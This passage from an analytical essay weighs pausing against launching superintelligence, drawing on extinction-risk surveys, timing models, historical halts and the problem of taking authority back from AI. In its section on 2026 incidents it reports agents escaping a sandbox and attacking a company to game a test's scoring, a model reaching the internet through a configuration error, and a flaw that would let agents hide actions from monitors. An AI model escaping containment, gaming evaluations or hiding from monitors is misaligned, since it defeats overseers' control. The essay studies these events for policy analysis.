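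Constitutions often protect minorities from dangers that a majority wants to impose on them, which suggests requiring a supermajority and a low limit on the risk. But too high a requirement would bring back the individual veto, and with it the permanent ban that Häggström calls a bit much. No threshold between a simple majority and unanimity is obviously correct. A majority in one country would have even less authority to impose the risk, because a launch in California would endanger people in Lagos who had no vote.

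The same limits apply to a majority that votes to wait. It could give a moratorium legitimacy and make it easier to enforce, but it couldn't make the moratorium safe or consent on behalf of the woman with heart failure. A world vote also might not produce a majority. Suppose 35 per cent want to launch, 40 per cent want a prohibition and the rest can't decide. The outcome then depends on which option needs a majority, because the world would wait if launching needed one, and a launch would go ahead if prohibiting it did.

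The choice between those two rules has to rest on something other than the vote. One consideration is whether people can withdraw their consent, as patients and volunteers in medical trials usually can. People who had voted for a prohibition could change their minds at the next election, provided that they were still alive and the prohibition had not become permanent in practice, but those who had voted for a launch could withdraw their consent only if the machine allowed it.

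## Whether the two dangers are equally well supported

Voters, regulators and anyone who applies Steel's consistency test need to know how likely each catastrophe is. Manson's parity argument leaves out likelihood, because it lets a bare possibility count on both sides. A stricter standard of evidence helps only if people hold both dangers to it. Someone can easily, without noticing, demand proof that a machine would kill everyone while accepting without evidence that the same machine would cure old age, or do the reverse.

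### What AI researchers estimate

The broadest recent evidence about the danger of empowering a superintelligence comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

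AI Impacts asked for the chance that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was higher, at about 18 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three wordings, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the previous round, in which 2,778 researchers took part and between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

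People often overstate the result. On Washington State television, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, gave the median view as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). But the question also covered futures in which people survive without power. It asked about AI progress in general, so the answers mix the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence with the chance that it turns out badly. A respondent who answered 10 per cent, and who thinks superintelligence has an even chance of arriving and is the only source of danger, is implying a 20 per cent risk if it arrives.

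The answers also depend on the wording. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some critics of the 2023 round complained that its wording encouraged extreme answers. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underrated the method, perhaps partly because the group described it too briefly. Nine in ten people invited to the latest round did not reply, and nobody knows whether they worry less. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented too, since those companies now publish less.

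Some of those researchers have since given their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10 per cent. These people know the systems well, but they are a small and self-selected group. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva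 existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges this about its interviewees, whom it found through its own contacts, and says that people with something to say were likelier to accept.

Smaller polls show wide disagreement. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg said 60 to 80 per cent, some researchers called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and others thought too little is known to give any estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or higher, as Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité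 ?* reports. Of the same researchers, 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. These answers are compatible, since someone can expect AI to turn out well and still see a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

The evidence for the danger of empowering a superintelligence meets a moderate standard, because several polls using different methods found that many informed people take the danger seriously. It doesn't meet a strict standard, because nobody has a track record of predicting events like this, and agreement among forecasters doesn't make up for that.

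### The incidents of 2026

Until July 2026, the case rested mostly on theory and laboratory experiments. That month, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to beat it. The staff running the test had not known about the attack, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

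These events are good evidence for some parts of the precautionary argument. Isolation failed, many agents cooperated on something nobody had asked for, and they broke the law to do an ordinary task. That makes it harder to believe that a laboratory could safely study a far more capable system just by keeping it off the network.

The evidence is much weaker for the rest of the argument. The agents seem to have been pursuing a good score, which is very different from seeking power over people. They harmed computers and the people who depend on them, but killed nobody. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* discusses how a system would get from hacking to spreading a deadly pathogen. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that it could trick a person into making one, and Soares suggests that it could use an automated laboratory. No incident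 so far has tested either idea.

How much the incidents should change anyone's estimate of the danger depends on how much more likely they are if superintelligence is dangerous than if it is safe. Someone might start with a 10 per cent estimate that a superintelligence built with present methods would turn against people. If such incidents are three times as likely when that is true, the estimate should rise to 25 per cent. If they are only 1.2 times as likely, because a hurried company would let clumsy agents out of a badly sealed test in either case, it should rise to about 12 per cent. Nobody has measured this ratio, so informed people can read the same investigation and draw different conclusions.

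Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction give critics too little to check. She is right about many of these predictions, but some of the intermediate claims are testable, such as whether agents can escape confinement or behave differently when there are signs that nobody is watching. The prediction that superintelligence would cure ageing within a few years is no easier to check in advance than predictions of extinction.

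### Measured deaths and predicted cures

Critics of waiting often fail to distinguish between the claims that people are dying now, that superintelligence would prevent those deaths, and that something else may destroy humanity in the meantime. The quality of the evidence for these claims varies greatly.

Nobody seriously disputes that 170,000 people die each day, and no danger on either side is better documented. But we can know how many people die without knowing how many of those deaths a superintelligence would prevent, just as a hospital can know how many patients it loses without knowing whether a new drug would help them.

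The claim that superintelligence would soon prevent them is a forecast. Bostrom expects superintelligence to devise cures for all diseases and therapies that restore old people to youthful health, for example by regrowing the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease. He treats these as realistic and imminent once a superintelligence guides research, but he assumes this more than he argues for it. He cites a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that makes the case in more detail. Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He pointed out that some drugs already lengthen the lives of rats by a quarter or more, and that life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century. He also listed things that intelligence cannot speed up, such as how quickly cells, animals and patients respond.

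Clinical trials are the most obvious delay, though they would hold up a very effective treatment less than a weak one. If 20,000 people aged 70 joined a trial, and half of them received a therapy that gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 200 of the untreated people would die in the first year, at a typical rich-country rate of about 2 per cent, compared with 7 of the treated. Doctors would soon notice the difference. But the trial could not establish the life expectancy of 1,400 years in Bostrom's calculations. A therapy that postponed cancer and dementia by a decade would look just as good after one year, and even a 30-year trial would cover only about 2 per cent of the predicted lifespan.

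Biology may also be harder than the optimists expect. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, compares designing a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. If making a working virus were simple, he says, "drug design would be very easy." Xing was arguing that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity with a pathogen, but if biology makes that difficult, it probably makes quick cures difficult too.

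The two tasks are not equally hard, however. A weapon is easier to make in one respect, because it only has to kill, while a medicine has to cure without doing serious harm. But a plague must reach almost everyone to cause extinction, while a cure does some good even if it reaches only one patient. I would not put much weight on either difference without a biologist's help.

Uncertainty about the cures affects Bostrom's comparison less than one might expect. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10 per cent chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise gives them 60, his figure for a world in which ageing proves untreatable. The average is then 194 years, and the highest extinction risk at which launching now gives a longer average life than never launching falls from 97 to 79 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of the long life, it falls to about 46 per cent. But in the 10 per cent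 case, nearly three-quarters of the average comes from the unlikely outcome. Anyone persuaded by that average can't then dismiss a one-in-ten chance of extinction as too speculative to influence policy.

### Extinction from other causes

Nobody can measure the chance that nuclear war, an engineered plague or something else will end humanity, since nothing has done so before. Bostrom gives no figure, but Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He put the chance from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty and from nuclear war at one in a thousand.

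A more systematic attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported on in 2023. In it, 80 experts debated with 89 *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. The median expert estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent overall, 3 per cent from AI, 1 per cent from engineered pathogens and about half a per cent from nuclear war. The median superforecaster estimate was 1 per cent overall and 0.38 per cent from AI. Months of debate hardly brought the two groups closer together.

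When the institute later checked the short-range questions whose answers were known, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress and that neither had been clearly more accurate. Forecasters have done better on some newer questions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they were about right on AI test scores for 2025 but underestimated revenue growth. However, predicting next year's test scores correctly is only weak evidence that someone can predict extinction.

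These forecasts have one advantage over the surveys of AI researchers because the same method produced the figures for both dangers. The table applies Binder's survival model to them, treating each AI estimate as the risk of launching now and spreading the risk from all other causes evenly over the period.

| Source of the estimates | Extinction by AI | Extinction by other causes | Best wait if safety improves 10% a year | Best wait if it improves 1% a year |
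|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.6% | 15 years | None |
| Experts in the tournament | 3% | 3% | 20 years | None |
| Ord | 10% | 7% | 25 years | 34 years |

The figures are rough, partly because I got the third column by subtracting the AI risk from each total, and medians don't subtract exactly. Ord counts lasting collapse and tyranny as well as extinction, and all the AI estimates allow for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. Still, the tournament's two groups disagreed about AI by a factor of eight, and their estimates lead to nearly the same wait. People who doubt that AI will destroy humanity usually doubt that anything else will. The model's best date depends mainly on the relative size of the two dangers, so it hardly moves if both are a fifth as large.

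The speed of safety research matters far more than the danger from other causes. If research improves safety by 10 per cent a year, even Ord's figures favour launching now only if the danger from other causes is about fifteen times his estimate. If it improves safety by 1 per cent a year, both groups' figures from the tournament favour launching at once. An advocate of speed therefore gains more by showing that safety research is slow than by showing that the danger from other causes is high.

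The forecasts from 2020 and 2022 may already be out of date, because AI weaker than superintelligence can add to the danger of waiting. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Anthropic and Google have disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. It also describes a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which more than 270 experts gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if developers add no further safeguards. The threshold for catastrophic harm was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. Some of that harm could come from systems that companies would still sell during a pause on superintelligence, so it is partly a danger of waiting.

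### Deep uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that such uncertain numbers shouldn't be relied on and that we should go ahead with AI. Nobody who saw the first printing presses foresaw what they would do, and he thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thinks that long discussion makes people gloomier, because it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a complicated society holds together. He still supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

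The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that the future will be fine because it is completely uncertain. His counterexample is an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would not know what to expect from it, and their uncertainty would not reassure them.

Alexander considers three ways to fill the gap. Cowen might mean that inventions have almost never killed everybody, so the base rate is near zero. But the base rate is near 100 per cent if one instead counts cases in which a more intelligent species replaced its predecessors. Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of a hundred scenarios. By that reasoning, though, anyone could make the danger from the starship as small as they liked by inventing more reasons for a peaceful visit. Finally, he might think that a danger without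 proof counts as zero. Some doctors reasoned that way early in the Covid-19 pandemic about whether the virus could pass between people, and they were wrong.

Alexander's reply succeeds against the agnostic argument. Not knowing what AI will do is no reason to think that the chance of extinction is small, and Cowen doesn't stay agnostic, since he expects the good effects to outweigh the bad considerably. But Alexander goes too far in suggesting that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50 per cent chance. Extinction, lasting tyranny and a golden age can't each have a 50 per cent chance. The answer would then depend on how one divides up the possibilities, which is the mistake he finds in counting scenarios. His own estimate of 33 per cent comes, as he says, from having thought about the question, and it needs his reasons to support it.

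Cowen has a second argument, which Alexander barely addresses. Cowen says the peaceful decades Americans are used to were going to end anyway, so there is "no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table." He adds that AI could help against other existential risks, that China might otherwise build it first, and that international cooperation is not realistic.

This argument survives because it does not depend on uncertainty being safe. It is a form of the symmetry objection, and Cowen is right that waiting would not preserve the world as it is. But this does not justify his conclusion that "we should take the plunge". The end of American dominance would be a great upheaval but not extinction, and a world that is changing anyway might be a poor place to add a dangerous machine. To justify his advice, Cowen would have to compare the dangers, but his agnosticism implies that he should not try.

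### Why vague numbers favour neither side

Estimates of extinction risk can change greatly with the format of the question. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5 per cent when asked for a percentage, and about one in 15 million when asked for odds of one in some number. When estimates are this unstable, people are tempted to round the danger they doubt down to zero and still count the other.

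Rounding the probabilities of both dangers down removes the case for waiting and much of the case for hurrying. Rounding both up restores Manson's parity. Tomasik's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* argues that assuming great harm can be as short-sighted as assuming none. He imagines two new pesticides, each tested in one preliminary study, and only the first looks likely to cause cancer. A regulator that assumes the worst of everything unproven must treat them alike. Tomasik thinks it would do better to estimate the chances at, say, 0.9 and 0.4 and admit that the figures are rough. He still advises caution with transformative technologies, for much the same reason that Bostrom gave in 2003.

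In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio asks for "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. That is a fair reply to people who dismiss the risk, but it settles less when he weighs the benefits. He argues that doubling life expectancy is not worth a risk of everyone dying, and that it may be better to find a cure for cancer a bit later. Whether he is right depends on how large the risk is, how much later the cure comes, and the risk of everyone dying during the delay.

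A vague estimate can be good enough to act on if every figure in its range leads to the same choice. Ord's figure for dangers other than AI is about 0.08 per cent a year. At that rate, if research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, waiting gives humanity a better chance of survival whenever the launch risk is above about 0.7 per cent. Someone who can say only that the risk lies between 2 and 40 per cent therefore knows enough to choose waiting. If research cuts the risk by only a hundredth each year, the threshold rises to 7 per cent, which falls inside that range, so the estimate is too vague to decide between waiting and launching.

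Some evidence does little to favor one forecast over the other, because it strengthens both. Both depend on a machine that can do in years what people could not do in centuries. Anything that makes such a machine more believable, such as faster progress in mathematics or engineering, raises the chance of cures and also the harm that a hostile system could do. Evidence about what such a system would aim at doesn't strengthen both forecasts in this way, and there is much less of it.

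### What would change the estimates

The most useful evidence would come from tests of a system's aims that researchers had checked for accuracy. One team could train systems with hidden goals and mix them with ordinary ones, and another could try to pick them out without knowing how many there were. If testers kept finding nearly all of them as the systems grew more capable, the estimated risk of launching a system that passed should fall. If they found a smaller share each year, a pass by the most capable system would be weak evidence that it had no hidden goal. A blind test still couldn't prove that a goal that arose by accident would be as easy to find as one researchers had planted.

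Researchers could also measure how fast safety improves, since the waits in the table depend most on this rate. They might compare systems of roughly equal ability, built a year apart, by counting how often each exceeds its permitted scope when it has something to gain. A steady fall of 10 per cent a year would support a pause of decades. If there were no fall, waiting would have to be justified by other benefits, such as better defences against plagues.

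Evidence on life extension could come from a therapy that lowers the death rate of old people in a large trial. If scientists found one without superintelligence, waiting would do less harm, as in Bostrom's variant with fewer deaths before the launch. The discovery would also make treating ageing seem more feasible, and so raise the benefit a superintelligence might add, but the first effect probably matters more when choosing a launch date. Trial results for drugs designed with AI are another early sign. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and if those designed with AI kept failing at that rate, quick cures would look less likely.

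Estimates of the other dangers should rise after a near miss with an engineered pathogen or if trials found that ordinary chatbots help untrained people make one. They should fall if governments reliably screened orders for synthetic DNA or dismantled most of their nuclear weapons.

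## Whether waiting or empowering can be undone

People can act on better estimates only if the choice is still open when they have them. In the timing models it always is, since people wait until the chosen date and then launch. In the option-value example, waiting was better than empowering immediately only if the chance that waiting would permanently close the option was below about 44 per cent. Critics of a pause argue that a halt on AI could easily continue after the reasons for it have gone, or end in a way that leaves the world in more danger than before. It may be just as hard to take back authority already given to a machine.

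### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The one that most damages the case for waiting is that a short pause could become a ban. Governments might make the pause permanent by law, or keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

He suggests two reasons why they might keep extending it. First, people give immediate consequences far more weight than later ones. Someone who has resolved to swim may still balk at the cold water, which taken literally would imply a discount rate of about 50 per cent a minute. On launch day the danger is immediate and most of the benefit is years away, so officials may postpone the launch for a year and then face the same choice again. Second, the people in charge may always be neither very old nor very ill, and so personally able to wait for decades. By the time those decades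 have passed, others in the same position have replaced them.

Turnover among the people in charge probably wouldn't cause endless delay by itself, even in Bostrom's simple timing model. Suppose they are always in their forties, with a yearly death rate of 0.2 per cent instead of the 2.5 per cent he assumes for everyone. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait about 27 years under his formula instead of 8 months. By then the risk is about 1.2 per cent, and successors with the same preferences would launch. Endless delay would need another cause, such as the swimmer's reluctance. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, and he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body free to choose its own date.

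A halt can also fail to stop research, which may go underground or move to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. Governments that sign a treaty may cheat. If the halt exempts national security, research shifts from civilian laboratories to the military, where there is less public oversight and a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power.

Ending a halt may become more dangerous the longer it lasts. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody may train larger systems, developers can use all the accumulated improvements at once when the halt ends. In his model of safety deadlines, Gan assumes that computing power quadruples each year. At that rate, developers would have 64 times as much after a three-year halt as they had at the start. They might then skip the intermediate systems whose smaller failures could have given warning. Officials who foresaw such a jump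 would have a reason to extend the halt, which would make the eventual jump larger.

Bostrom fears that enforcing a pause could push the future in a totalitarian direction, because a government that can inspect every data centre and track every chip has a strong apparatus of control. He also lists the risk that if people halt too early and nothing happens, they may refuse to halt later, when it would help. Similarly, if campaigners' warnings go unheeded and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to them.

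Bostrom calls these failures "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. Their probabilities can't simply be added together, because some failures make others less likely. If a halt leaks to other countries, for example, it is unlikely to become a permanent ban, because somebody will build superintelligence. He also grants that a failed campaign might do some good, for instance by making governments more willing to fund safety research.

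### Three kinds of pause

The risks of a pause depend on who pauses. A developer with a lead over its rivals can use some of that lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop too. Its weakness is that leads are short, a small number of months by his estimate.

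A government moratorium can last longer, possibly too long. It also brings risks of bureaucracy, militarization and coups by the people in power. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it follows a mass movement against AI, which might stigmatize the whole idea of superintelligence. Governments could instead allow a launch once a system meets safety standards. Bostrom considers this better in theory but doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

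An international prohibition, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, could remove the military exemption if it covered everyone and inspectors could verify it. Bostrom thinks this kind of prohibition is the most likely to lead to permanent abandonment, because no country would still be developing the technology. Without tight enforcement, development would continue only in covert programmes and the least cooperative states. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as dangerous systems approached, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

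The models recommend waits of different lengths, which need different kinds of pause. A developer might manage the nine months that Bostrom's person-affecting scenarios sometimes call for by using up its lead. The 29-year wait in the example based on humanity's survival would need a treaty, which would not end on its own.

### Does a long pause need a police state?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a long pause was a real possibility and probably a bad idea. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose open-ended legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might pass such limits openly, extend a temporary halt, or tighten safety rules until nobody could comply. He expected a temporary halt to be extended by default, because a system might hide its intentions even under close examination and he saw no way to prove it safe.

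Barnett also thought that maintaining such a halt for more than a few decades would probably take a world government and a global police state. Most governments want to get rid of tax havens but have failed, and a country that defied the halt might gain far more than a tax haven does. The cost of cheating would also fall over time. In his example, an international ban on chip technology raises the price of hardware by 1,000 per cent. If the price of computing halves every two to three years, as it has historically, this would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. If better algorithms also halve the computing needed every nine months, as one estimate for image recognition found, it would take about two years.

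AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies with the example of American nuclear power. Regulators tightened the rules until new plants became uneconomical, and no plant begun after 1978 opened until 2023. The rest of the economy kept growing, although someone who learned of that gap in 1978 might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state. In 1973 officials expected reactors to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but the share has stayed at about 20 per cent since the late 1980s.

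AI Impacts lists other technologies that ordinary institutions have held back, including geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. When regulation crushes a centre of innovation in one country, it seldom drives it to another. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and AI algorithms should improve much more slowly once money and talent go elsewhere. AI Impacts acknowledges that some restrictions have failed, such as the treaty against biological weapons that the Soviet Union signed while continuing its secret programme, and that most of its evidence concerns halts of about 50 years. It doubts that a police state would maintain a 1,000-year halt better than ordinary rules, since either would have to persuade each new generation.

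This reply is fairly convincing about the police state, at least for a few decades, but it makes a permanent ban easier to imagine. Nuclear construction in the United States stalled for a generation without any vote to abolish it. Barnett's two fears are also in tension, because a halt that is hard to maintain is less likely to become permanent, and one that ordinary regulators can maintain easily is less likely to require a police state.

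The two sides also disagree about how bad life without superintelligence would be. AI Impacts quotes Scott Alexander's estimate that without AI there is more than an even chance of ending up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. AI Impacts thinks none of the problems he names carries close to an even chance of death or dystopia. His two figures are hard to compare because the first combines extinction with national decline, from which countries can recover.

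### Past halts

Four earlier halts show how differently a pause can end.

| Halt | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, which join genes from different organisms | 1974, when leading biologists asked colleagues to hold off | A 1975 conference agreed on safety conditions, and American guidelines followed in 1976 |
| American funding for research that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous | October 2014 | December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced the halt |
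| Civilian supersonic flight over the United States | 1973 | A 2025 presidential order told regulators to lift the ban |
| German nuclear power | March 2011, with a three-month shutdown of the oldest reactors | Parliament voted that summer to close all of them, and the last three shut in April 2023 |

The people who imposed the two short halts planned from the start how to end them. The biologists' 1974 letter called for a conference, and the American government announced a review of the risks together with its 2014 funding pause. In both cases researchers wanted to resume work, and rules were ready to replace the halt. The halt on recombinant DNA seems to have brought agreement more than knowledge, since much of the reassuring evidence came later, from experiments under the new rules. A halt can also return after it ends, as happened in May 2025, when a presidential order again paused federal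 funding for the most dangerous research of the kind halted in 2014.

The supersonic ban had no such exit, because it limited speed instead of noise and a quieter aircraft could not satisfy it. The shutdown after the Fukushima accident was only part of the reason Germany gave up nuclear power, though Germany looks like the clearest example of a brief pause becoming permanent. An earlier government had legislated for a nuclear phase-out in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed it as recently as 2010.

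Four cases can't establish how often halts harden. If someone starts with no idea of the rate, treats these four as a random sample and counts Germany and the supersonic ban as halts that hardened, they can conclude only that the rate is probably between about 19 and 81 per cent. They should give a 39 per cent chance that it is below the 44 per cent limit from the option-value example. That chance nearly doubles, to 73 per cent, if they count the supersonic ban as a halt that ended because of the 2025 order, and either classification is debatable. The sample also isn't random, because people remember the famous cases and forget halts that nobody disputed.

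None of the four required rival powers to trust one another. Nuclear testing is a closer precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and soon set off the largest bomb in history. In 1963 the three agreed to ban all tests except underground ones. That ban is still in force, but it let weapons research continue. A ban on superintelligence could not allow this so easily, because research is what it would aim to stop.

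AI companies also have much more to gain from ending a halt than biologists or aircraft makers did, so a halt is less likely to become permanent and more likely to collapse early. A recognizable end point might reduce both risks. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a proposal to pause only until governments have set up a regulatory agency, which people could verify. But a regulator can still impose what amounts to a ban, as the nuclear example suggests.

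### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently halted some of their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code. It said the wider security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after smaller-scale work had resumed, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

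In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

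On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The delay did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which Amodei calls the delay substantial. He says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China.

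Smaller-scale research continues during the halt, and the company says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Within hours of the announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

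These episodes are good evidence that a laboratory can stop its largest runs and, in OpenAI's case, start them again. In stopping, a developer also gives up some of its lead, and the 14-day rule suggests that it thinks it can give up only a little.

The halts are weak evidence about a treaty. OpenAI decided for itself when to restart and had strong commercial reasons to do so, so a quick restart was likely whether or not treaties tend to harden. Nobody had to persuade a rival government, set up an inspectorate or repeal a law. The halts were also too short to test the fear of a sudden jump. At fourfold yearly growth, computing power rises by about 4 per cent in 11 days and 17 per cent in six weeks, compared with 64-fold over three years. The companies' reluctance to wait longer also doesn't show that governments would be equally reluctant, since a treaty would hold back their competitors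 too.

### Taking authority back

Whether people could withdraw authority from a superintelligence depends first on what they had let it do. If it only answered questions, they could stop asking and keep what they had learned. For example, a drug it had designed would still work after they switched it off. Authority to run something is harder to withdraw, because the benefit ends when the system stops and there may be nobody left to take over, as when a hospital has let its pharmacists go.

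A system's authority can become hard to undo without anyone deciding that it should be permanent. If a grid company stopped training operators and lost a tenth of those remaining each year, fewer than half would be left after seven years. Officials could also postpone switching the system off every year, because doing so would cause certain disruption immediately, while the danger of leaving it on would be uncertain and in the future. The same tendency to procrastinate that can delay a launch can therefore prolong the system's authority afterwards.

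Concentrated power would create a different obstacle, because the people able to withdraw a superintelligence's authority might be the ones who gain most from leaving it in place. A company whose revenue came from the system would be reluctant to give it up, and a ruler who had used it to seize power would be even more reluctant. Rival governments that had each put a superintelligence in charge of their defences would be afraid to disconnect theirs first. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent, since about ten countries have built them and only South Africa has dismantled an arsenal it built itself.

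Copies make withdrawal harder still. AI Impacts argues that stopping people from inventing a technology is much easier than stopping its spread, because by then the designs exist and everyone can see the benefits. If a thief copied a superintelligence's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run it, switching off the original would not stop the copy. Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly to protect its weights.

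The system might also resist. In 2026 people could still stop the systems involved, and OpenAI halted its runs once staff understood what had happened. But in OpenAI's tests during the September halt, agents escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune. METR and Redwood also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. Testers had told the agents in OpenAI's tests to try to escape, so the results are evidence of ability, not of a wish to resist. OpenAI also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they did. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at finding such routes and hiding its use of them.

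Some grants of authority are therefore much riskier than others. People could probably withdraw a system's authority to propose drugs or check mathematical proofs, as long as they kept the system contained. Authority over weapons, its own servers or the training of its successors would help the system, or whoever controlled it, stop people from withdrawing that authority. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a small early limit on authority over training successors.

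People can still repeal an entrenched ban, as the order on supersonic flight shows after 52 years, whereas taking authority back from a hostile superintelligence might need its cooperation. But repeal comes too late for everyone who died during the ban. The case for waiting would also be weaker if people could sometimes take authority back. In the option-value example, if they could do so in time with two out of five unsafe systems, the highest tolerable chance that waiting closes the option would fall from 44 to about 22 per cent.
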